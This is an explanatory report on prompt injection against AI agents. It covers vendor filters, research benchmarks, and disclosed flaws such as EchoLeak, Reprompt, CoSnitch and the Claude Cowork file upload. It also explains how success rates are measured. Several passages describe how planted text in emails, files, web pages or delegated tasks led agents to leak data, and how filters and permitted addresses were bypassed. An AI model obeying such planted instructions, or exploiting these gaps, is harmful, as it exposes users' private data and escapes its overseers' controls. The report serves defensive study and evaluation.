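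Setup steps, which prepare the machine for the agent, are exempt too. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that customers should not treat it as a complete security solution. Copilot's code review has its own firewall section, so tightening the rules for the cloud agent does not necessarily change them for code review. By default, the administrators of individual code repositories can also add addresses to the permitted list.

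| Product | Point inspected | What is left out | Default state | Action on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | User input; marked documents; tool responses for Foundry agents | Documents without markers, for the document check; agents built outside Foundry's Agent Service | User check on; document check not in the default list; spotlighting off | Label or block for models; block for agents |
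| Bedrock prompt attack filter | Tagged text with InvokeModel; message text with Converse | Untagged text with InvokeModel; tool results, definitions and arguments with Converse | Inactive until the customer sets up a guardrail | Block, or detect without acting |
| Copilot firewall | Network requests from processes started through the Bash tool | MCP servers; setup steps; anything outside GitHub Actions | On, with a recommended list of permitted addresses | Block the request and post a warning |

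### A classifier's judgement and a fixed block

Prompt Shields and the Bedrock filter rely on classifiers, which are models trained on examples to estimate whether a piece of text is an attack. The Copilot firewall blocks or allows an address by checking it against a list, so the result for that address stays the same until somebody edits the list.

Suppose the school uses a classifier to check outgoing email for suspicious messages. It may catch attacks that nobody anticipated, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through, and an administrator can't know in advance which versions will. If the school instead limits the email tool to addresses on the parents' list, the administrator knows that no wording will get a message to a stranger. But the secretary can't email the museum until somebody adds it, and the rule won't stop a false pickup time from being sent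 to the parents, because they are permitted recipients.

A classifier can also change while its setting stays the same. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models behind its guardrails. This is useful when new attacks appear, but AWS recommends that customers keep testing, since results from before an update came from a different model.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) argues for deterministic enforcement. It says most agents now rely on either a defensive instruction to the model or a homemade list of permitted actions, and that both can fail silently. Microsoft released its alternative, the Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System (FIDES), in May. Microsoft also calls the homemade lists non-deterministic, but that doesn't fit a firewall like GitHub's, which always gives the same answer for a given address and leaves a warning each time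 it refuses one. The criticism is fairer if it means that such a list can determine where data may go but not whether particular data should go there.

### What happened when classifiers did read the text

A classifier in the right place may still miss an attack. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark released in October. They gave agents 40 realistic computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and planted instructions in the files, filenames, settings files, archives or command output that the agents would come across. The 56 attacks aimed to steal data, alter it without permission, gain extra privileges, damage the system or bring in harmful software.

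The researchers tested 19 models and recorded 41,824 attack runs, of which 26,220 had no added defence. An AI judge read each record and decided whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions. Noticing or discussing the text did not count. Without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6%. Separate automatic checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential, gave a rate of 15.4%.

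To compare defences, the team chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran them with five models. Without a defence, attacks on this harder set succeeded 58.2% of the time. The researchers then placed a classifier between the agent and its surroundings. They gave it the text the agent was about to read and asked whether that text was meant to override instructions or introduce malicious behaviour. If the classifier flagged the text, the agent received a placeholder instead.

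Attacks still succeeded 43.8% of the time with Qwen Guard as the classifier and 44.0% with Llama Guard. Both are designed to judge the safety of chat conversations. They inspected the right text but reduced the success rate by only about a quarter. In the terms used earlier, the path was inside C, but the filter misjudged the text that came along it.

The attacks themselves make this less surprising. One was an instruction to lower the version number of a software package, and another was an instruction to turn on detailed logging in a settings file. Developers make such changes all the time, and the wording contains nothing hateful, violent or obviously criminal. A classifier trained on dangerous chat messages will find few of the signs it learned to detect. These instructions are attacks because they came from a file and the user never asked for them.

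Telling the model itself to be careful worked much better. The researchers put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow only that, and repeated the reminder after everything it read. The attack success rate fell to 14.3%. Labelling each piece of outside text by its origin, with a warning not to obey it, reduced the rate to 25.7%. This is the closest defence in the study to Microsoft's spotlighting, although it leaves the text readable. Both methods had uneven effects on ordinary work. The bracketed instruction raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points for one Gemini model and lowered it by 16.9 points for a Gemma model.

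Nguyen and colleagues did not test Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails or the Copilot firewall, so these figures are not direct evidence about those products. A classifier trained specifically on injections might do better than one designed for chat. The comparison between defences is also imperfect, because for four of the five models the researchers ran the instruction-based methods on only seven of the ten tasks. In a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases, the AI judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people agreed that the agent had followed the attack.

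The software around the model also made a large difference. The main tests used a simple agent that could run any command. When the researchers repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 of 456 worked again. The models and attacks were the same, so a success rate measured on one agent may not hold for another.

INFUSE also tested fixed rules as a protection, adapting two systems, Progent and CaMeL, to check every command against rules derived from the user's original task. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks for any of the five models. With Progent, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four models with usable measurements lost roughly two thirds to three quarters of their ability to complete tasks. INFUSE limits this finding to its own adaptations, which had to work with an agent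 that does everything through typed commands. Such an agent is far harder to restrict than an email tool with a fixed list of parents, because the command that edits a settings file for the user is much the same as the one that edits it for an attacker, so a rule that permits the first will often permit the second.

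## How new features open paths the setting was not built for

AI assistants usually gain features after people have started using them, and each feature can open a path that an older filter doesn't inspect. ChatGPT began as a chat window, and OpenAI later let it browse the web, remember conversations and connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, notes that users can link an account in a few clicks and that memory is on by default.

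### What each feature adds

For example, the manager of a veterinary practice might turn on an AI assistant's prompt injection filter in the first week. At launch, the assistant answers typed questions, reads files that staff upload and searches a shared folder of the practice's documents, and the filter inspects all three.

Even in a plain chat window, people can paste in text that somebody else wrote. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user seems to want, and here the user had entered the instruction themselves.

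Retrieval, the automatic search for documents relevant to a question, lets people who can't log in to the assistant reach the model by writing a document that it later finds. At the practice, one such person might be a supplier whose price list a receptionist saved in the shared folder.

Tools can also bring in text from sources that nobody at the practice chose, since a web search can return any page. Checking a tool doesn't show that its results are safe. Anthropic notes that a GitHub connector can pass a malware check and still load a file with planted instructions. A tool that runs on another company's servers can also change after the customer approves it.

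A connected account gives the AI both text from strangers and private data. Anyone who knows the practice's email address can write to its inbox, which also holds pet owners' addresses and unpaid bills.

Memory lets a planted instruction outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Anthropic warns that an injection in an agent's memory or saved files reloads every time the agent starts. A filter on incoming content may have only one chance to catch it, when it first arrives from a web page or an email, because after that the agent loads it from its own storage.

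Finally, the practice lets its assistant exchange tasks with other agents, such as one that orders supplies. After two years the list looks like this:

| Path | At launch | Two years later | Filter inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff messages, including pasted text | Open | Open | Yes |
| Uploaded files | Open | Open | Yes |
| Shared folder | Open | Open | Yes |
| Web pages | Not available | Open | No |
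| Connected mailbox | Not available | Open | No |
| Stored memory | Not available | Open | No |
| Tasks from other agents | Not available | Open | No |

The share of open paths that the filter covers is the number of paths in both E and C, divided by the number in E:

|E ∩ C| / |E|

At launch, the setting covered all three paths. Two years later, it covers three of seven, or about 43%. If the manager still believes that it covers everything, they have false assurance about four paths.

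The same filter now stops a smaller share of attacks. Suppose it catches 90% of the attacks in text it inspects, and attacks are spread evenly across the open paths. At launch, it catches 90% of all attacks. Two years later, it inspects only three of the seven open paths and catches about 39% of attacks (3/7 of 90%), even though it is just as accurate on the text it inspects. Real attacks would not be spread evenly. An attacker who learned which paths the filter skips would use those, and the filter would catch none of the attempts. The paths also differ in risk, since any stranger can write to the mailbox but only staff can save a file to the shared folder.

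The table covers the ways malicious text can get in, but the harm it can do also depends on what the assistant can send out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, warns in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* about any system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a means of sending data out. At launch, the practice's assistant could only write on the screen. If the filter missed an instruction in an uploaded file, the worst result was a bad answer. Once the assistant can send email, the same missed instruction could make it send the client list to a stranger, even though the filter has covered uploaded files all along.

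Each new way out can also add one combination to test for every way in. At launch, there were three ways in and one way out, which gave three combinations. With seven ways in and three ways out (the screen, email and web requests), there are up to 21.

A vendor can extend the filter each time it adds a feature. Anthropic argues that results from network tools need the same scrutiny as web pages, and says that Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, can inspect tool results before they reach the model. But the customer can't tell from the switch whether the vendor has extended the filter to a new feature.

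### EchoLeak: three safeguards, two of them incomplete

Several vendors' safeguards have turned out to cover too little. An early, well-documented case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee an email. The press described it as "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

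Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the case in *EchoLeak*, using Aim Labs' account. Copilot had three relevant safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses.

The classifier was in a position to catch the email but misjudged it, because the wording resembled an ordinary business request. The other two safeguards had gaps in coverage. The link filter recognised one way of writing a link but missed another. The browser rule blocked unknown addresses but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from elsewhere, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own systems.

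New paths therefore explain only part of EchoLeak. Copilot's designers had expected hostile email and built a check for it, but they had not fully accounted for how many ways data could get out once the assistant was placed inside a large set of connected products. The Teams service was useful and legitimate, and became a leak only when combined with a model that had read both a stranger's email and the company's files.

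Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that the patches also reportedly let customers keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in some situations. This would block the attack at its entry point, but Copilot's answers would leave out relevant emails.

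### Reprompt: a safeguard on the first request only

The Reprompt attack affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. A web link to Copilot can contain a prompt, which Copilot runs when the page opens. This makes prompts easy to share, but it also lets whoever writes the link choose the prompt. As Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* explains, Copilot treated that prompt as if the user had typed it.

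Copilot had a safeguard against leaking personal data in web requests. *Reprompt*, by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, reports that the safeguard applied only to the first request. Varonis thinks Microsoft probably did this for speed. A tester who tried one request would have seen the protection work, but agents now routinely make several requests in a row, and the safeguard did not cover the later ones.

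Goodin (2026) reports in *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* that the researchers obtained a user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The leak continued after the user closed the chat. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, and PointGuard AI's *Copilot "Reprompt" Attack Enables Session Hijack and Data Exfiltration* lists no evidence that real attackers had used the flaw.

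Varonis said at the time that Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. That was true, but in June Varonis published a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature, SearchLeak, which could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers and that Varonis had demonstrated it, with no observed attacks.

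A third flaw, CoSnitch, shows how connected accounts increase the risk. It was again in Copilot Personal, and Kantra (2026) explains in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* that it could reach Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar, Outlook or OneDrive if the user had linked them. A person who used Copilot only for chat had much less to lose from the same click. Varonis reports in *CoSnitch* that it told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025 and that patches shipped on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign of real attacks. It sells data security products and benefits from publicity for such findings, but Microsoft patched all three flaws.

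### Claude Cowork: a permitted address that could do too much

Cowork runs inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. It can open only the folder the user chooses, and a network filter limits the addresses it can contact. One permitted address belongs to Anthropic, because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to work.

That service also accepts file uploads. Security researchers at PromptArmor showed that instructions planted in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the service. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic said the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox "worked perfectly."

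The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that PromptArmor published the flaw two days after Cowork's preview opened, and that the underlying weakness was known before Cowork existed. The gap therefore existed at launch, because Anthropic put a known weakness into a new product whose users would give it folders of private documents.

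Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a check inside the virtual machine that lets a request through only if it carries that machine's own login token. An upload to somebody else's account now fails, even though the address is still permitted. Anthropic's write-up mentions no real attack. The company says it now thinks of permitting an address as allowing everything a program can do there. By that standard, a permitted address can open a new path whenever the service behind it gains a function, even if nobody edits the list of permitted addresses.

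Fixing one way of leaking data can leave another open. After an earlier leak from ChatGPT's research agent, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, since an altered address can carry stolen data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how a Radware researcher then leaked data from connected accounts without altering any address, and showed that the attack could persist and leak later conversations. The researcher reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI patched it on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

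These cases are demonstrations by security researchers, and none of the published accounts mentions a victim. That is good news, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vendor may search its logs and not recognise an attack. Anthropic warns that when planted text in a tool's result steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### How a delegated task comes to look authorised

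In Reprompt, a stranger's text arrived as user input. The same can happen inside a product when one agent gives work to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how, because Anthropic had to deal with this problem in its own product.

Auto mode lets Claude Code work without the user approving each action. A second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions instead. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files that the agent has read, so text planted in a page can't influence it directly. It mainly checks whether the user authorised each action, which works only if the text labelled as the user's came from the user.

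The veterinary practice shows how this can go wrong without such a check:

1. A nurse asks the main agent to compare prices for bandages.
2. The agent opens a supplier's page, where planted text tells it to have the practice's client list sent to the supplier.
3. The agent is misled. It can't open client records itself, so it writes a task for the records agent, asking it to export the list and email it.
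4. The software starts the records agent with a fresh context window and puts the task where a user's request normally stands.
5. The records agent exports the list. Anyone comparing its actions with its request would find that they match.

The nurse never asked for the list, but the records agent cannot check this because its context does not include her request. Nor does it include the supplier's page, whose odd wording might have given the attack away. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow also depended on one agent recruiting another.

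Anthropic checks this handoff at both ends. When the main agent tries to delegate a task, the classifier first reviews it with the nurse's own words still available. A request to compare bandages plainly doesn't authorise an export of client records, so the classifier can block the task before the second agent starts. Anthropic says the check has to happen at this point, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's own choice.

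The other check runs when the second agent finishes. A harmless task can go wrong if the agent reads a hostile file along the way, so the classifier reviews everything the second agent did before its results go back to the main agent. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results and passes them on. This is a weaker measure, because the main agent may ignore the warning and any harmful action has already happened. Auto mode also reviews the second agent's individual actions as usual while it works, so the classifier has an earlier chance to stop a harmful one.

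A second agent's results can also mislead the main agent. Using a separate agent to read untrusted pages is a reasonable precaution if it returns only structured facts, such as a price and a delivery date. But Anthropic warns against trusting that agent's report more than an ordinary tool result just because it came from "us". If the report repeats a planted instruction, the extra trust helps the attacker.

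Anthropic has published test results for auto mode but no separate figures for the two handoff checks, so the effect of those checks is unknown. More people now depend on them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the built-in default for most sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still start in a mode that asks for approval. The same page lists separate safeguards for messages between Claude Code sessions, which no mode approves automatically, so Anthropic evidently regards those messages as a separate path.

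### Measuring injection in a six-agent system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested how far a defence on one path protects the others. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. One agent coordinated the work, and the rest retrieved documents, ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. All six had instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

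The researchers defined 14 types of attack and wrote 50 versions of each. Some attacks arrived in the user's input, in tool results or in messages between agents. The rest manipulated the coordinator, for example by getting it to send sensitive work to an agent that lacked the right controls. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

They then added four defences, one at a time and together. With message signing, each message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of where it came from, and agents set aside any message without a valid signature. Boundary checks inspected whatever entered or left an agent for unexpected formats, instructions and excessive length. The third defence restricted each agent's tools, and the fourth monitored messages for unusual patterns.

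| How the attack arrives | Instructions only | With message signing | With boundary checks | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 3.4% |

Signing cut attacks through messages between agents by about 90% but had no effect on attacks through tool results. Boundary checks greatly reduced attacks through tool results but did little to stop those through messages. An administrator who turned on only one could truthfully say that the system had a strong defence against prompt injection, but attackers would still succeed by another path 31% or 43% of the time, depending on which protection was on.

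The pattern is neat enough to deserve some suspicion. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a misled agent would sign the attacker's instruction like any other. The record of origin might help the receiving agent notice, but Paul and Nandy don't explain how it uses that record. Their figures are also puzzling. They credit signing with preventing three of the four types of attack between agents. The fourth, in which one agent floods another with text, initially succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the average success rate would have been 7%, well above the reported 2.8%.

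The boundary checks inspect messages at every agent's boundary and include a length limit meant to stop that kind of flooding, yet the attack success rate between agents stayed at 31%. Paul and Nandy also report an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but weighting their category figures by the number of attack types gives 3.2%.

These limitations make the exact percentages hard to rely on, but the broad result still holds. A defence on one path can leave another open because of where the defences are placed. The study used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported the highest success rate among three models for each attack. Current models may resist these attacks better. But the researchers used a fixed set of attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

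### Attacks split between agents

A filter on every path could still miss an attack that no single message contains in full. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies attacks that combine a phrase in the user's request with hidden text inside a third-party agent, such as a hotel-booking service. Each part is meant to look harmless, and the attack takes effect only when the coordinating agent happens to send the phrase to the compromised agent.

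The researchers simulated this with three small open models and three ways of connecting the agents, running 50 trials of each configuration. Before they tuned the attack, its average success rate was 23%, 30% or 33%, depending on the model. After they optimised where each part went and how likely the two parts were to meet, the averages rose to between 60% and 65%.

They also tested filters that people use in practice, including Prompt Guard and several versions of Llama Guard. These detected a fair number of the untuned attacks. Even the best filter's score fell sharply on the tuned attacks, and the smaller filters detected almost none of them.

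Unlike at the veterinary practice, the filters here did check the messages. But they checked each one separately, and the harm came from a combination that no single filter received. Catching it would require comparing what different agents had received. Paul and Nandy's monitor compares message patterns across agents, but none of their 14 attacks was split like this.

Arif and colleagues gave their attacker considerable advantages. The attacker controlled both the user's request and the hidden text, and part of the tuning raised the chance that the phrase would reach the compromised agent. In a real product, an outsider might have no influence over where the phrase goes. The design required the hidden text to be harmless without the phrase, but in one tuned configuration it set off the behaviour on its own in half of the trials. The simulated coordinator followed a simple probability rule,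 whereas real products may use a trained model or fixed assignments. A trial counted as a success when a reserved marker appeared in the compromised agent's output, so the figures measure how often the phrase and the hidden text met and took effect, not the chance that data would leave a real system.

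## What a reported success rate covers

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. It depends on which attacks testers choose, which version of the product they test, how many tries they allow and what they count as success. Testers can therefore honestly report very different rates for the same protection. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published many figures about it, including some unflattering ones.

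### What auto mode replaces

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, which suggests that many users approve them without reading. In auto mode, the classifier described earlier reviews the agent's actions instead. A separate probe scans the agent's tool results and adds a warning to text that looks like an injection. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

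Some actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits later through version control. Anthropic also tuned the classifier for problems other than injection: agents that overstep while trying to help and agents that misjudge what a command will affect. It argues that the classifier can block a dangerous action whatever caused it. That is plausible for an action like uploading passwords to an unknown server, which looks wrong whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

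Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, reports that interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, but the Anthropic page cited earlier excludes Enterprise. Either way, many people now rely on auto mode without having chosen it.

### No successes in 720 runs

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 runs against Claude Fable 5 succeeded, nor did any against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex with its comparable "Auto-review" mode, followed the attacker in 42 of 720 runs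 (5.83%).

Anthropic states several limits:

- The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026, which for Claude Code was 2.1.205. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.
- Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection for both agents, so the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions played no part.
- The attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among those reported.

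With all approvals skipped and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 runs, compared with none in auto mode. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes fell in the unprotected runs. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resisted these attacks, but almost no evidence of how much auto mode helped. The effect of Codex's check was much easier to see, because attacks there succeeded 19.03% of the time without it.

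A different test gives better evidence for auto mode. The Opus 5 system card, a report Anthropic published with the model in July, describes 129 browser environments in which an attacker made ten attempts in each. Against the older Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.08%, a single attempt, succeeded with auto mode on. For Opus 5, the rate fell from 3.7% to zero. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on for real users, but Anthropic removed them for the "without safeguards" runs. The drop therefore shows the combined effect of the probes and the classifier, which is more than a Cowork user would gain by switching auto mode on.

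People tend to drop a result's limits when they repeat it. Willison quotes a Twitter post suggesting that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", the trifecta being private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem. The Decoder's headline said that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, a whole class of attack, though the result was a count of runs in July and the article explained that the zero depended on auto mode.

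### What a zero can rule out

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. Suppose every run has the same chance p of succeeding and no run affects another. The chance of seeing no success in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

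p ≈ 3/n

With n = 720, the upper bound on the true success rate is 0.42%. If the true rate were higher, such a test would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of ending with no successes.

That calculation treats all 720 runs as independent, but the ten runs of a scenario share the same task and setting. If an agent that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the other nine runs add no information. The test then has only 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4.2%.

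The truth probably lies somewhere between the two. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For a rough idea of ρ, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran attacks that had already worked once. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although only a small percentage of all attempts on those models had succeeded. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. If the Trajectory Labs runs were similar, the 720 were worth about 131 independent trials, and the bound is 2.3%.

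All three bounds assume that the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks a user will face. Testing more attacks of the same kinds would make the estimate more precise for those kinds, but it wouldn't show how often other kinds succeed. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed a targeted attack that the commissioned test did not cover (discussed in Willison, 2026). It succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

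### How a small rate grows, and when it doesn't

An attacker usually needs only one success and can often try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The 720 runs could not rule out a success rate of 0.42%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 98.5% chance in 1,000. Emailing every address at a large company can easily amount to 1,000 attempts.

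The formula is useful as a warning, but its predictions are often inaccurate. The table compares them with published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's July system card and exclude additional safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers observed |
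|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 27 of 40 scenarios broken | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | 9 of 14 scenarios broken | 1 of 14 |

The last row shows the reason most clearly. The attacker made 2,800 attempts and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of them. The formula applies that average to every scenario, so it predicts successes spread across many scenarios when they all occurred in one.

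Whenever some targets are weaker than others, putting the average rate into the formula gives a higher answer than calculating each target separately and averaging the results. But for someone whose own setup resembles the weak scenario, the average rate is far too low. Publishing the number of scenarios broken as well as the share of attempts that succeeded, as Anthropic does in its system cards, helps readers notice this.

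The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it gives every attempt the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from failure is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

### Attacks that stay the same and attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is to replay a stored collection of attacks. This fixed test takes little effort and lets a vendor compare one version with the next. But the developers may have built the defence with those attacks in mind, and real attackers can change theirs. An adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and adjust. Anthropic warns in its July system card that fixed collections can give "a false sense of security".

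The warning cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). The published attack success rates for most of them were near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose and tuned the attack they thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

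Two of the defences resemble methods discussed earlier. One is a form of spotlighting, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, much like the reminder that did best against INFUSE's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for a standard collection of fixed attacks, but their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people together broke every scenario, while the fixed attacks broke none. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had a similar result with eight defences, each of which failed more than half the time.

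These attackers had large computing budgets, and in some tests they had access to the model's internal workings. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how many resources it would take. They also did not test auto mode, so their 90% does not estimate how often auto mode would fail. They did show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to how often someone actively trying to break the defence would succeed.

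By this standard, the Trajectory Labs test was fixed. Its attacks were optimised against Opus 4.7 and then used unchanged on the newer models. The browser test has the same limit. Anthropic's July system card placed it under a heading about adaptive attackers, but according to Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1, testers generated the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models.

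The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 shows how much the origin of an attack matters. Gray Swan organised it with AI companies and with government institutes in the UK and US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as agents. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, did not mention it in its reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results.

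The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor with a strong model could get an excellent score by testing it on attacks developed against a weak one. Trajectory Labs reduced this problem by starting from a fairly strong Claude model, but its attacks were still less demanding than ones tuned to Opus 5 would have been.

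The replay also gave different rates, 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five times the competition rates, because it left out the failed attempts. Neither set of rates describes everyday risk. The competitors could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attacks and knew which action they had to cause, while a stranger sending an email would have neither advantage. On the other hand, the requirement to hide the attack excluded harmful actions that the agent's reply revealed.

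### Nine defences over hundreds of rounds

An adaptive test can still mislead if it stops too soon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets and used an automated attacker to try to extract them by direct injection. The attacker made ten attempts per round and used the replies to improve the next ten. The researchers compared nine configurations, including one with no defence and one that combined all the defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and defender, with its built-in safety filters off.

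After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked effective. One that placed security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt had leaked in one of 250 attacks (0.4%), and that leak was trivial. By round 277 its leak rate was 3.8%, and the attacker had obtained nearly everything. The attacker had improved, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because one leak in 250 attacks gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.9% on the leak rate. The other defences that failed did so at rounds 39, 49, 84 and 247, usually after many rounds with almost no leaks.

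Deep and colleagues conclude that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can badly overestimate how well a defence works. Their results suggest that even 100 rounds is too few, since two of the five defences had still not been broken at round 200.

Only the configurations with an output filter prevented every leak. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the developer's instructions, which held the secrets. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000. With the smaller number, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, far lower than any bound Anthropic can claim from 720 runs.

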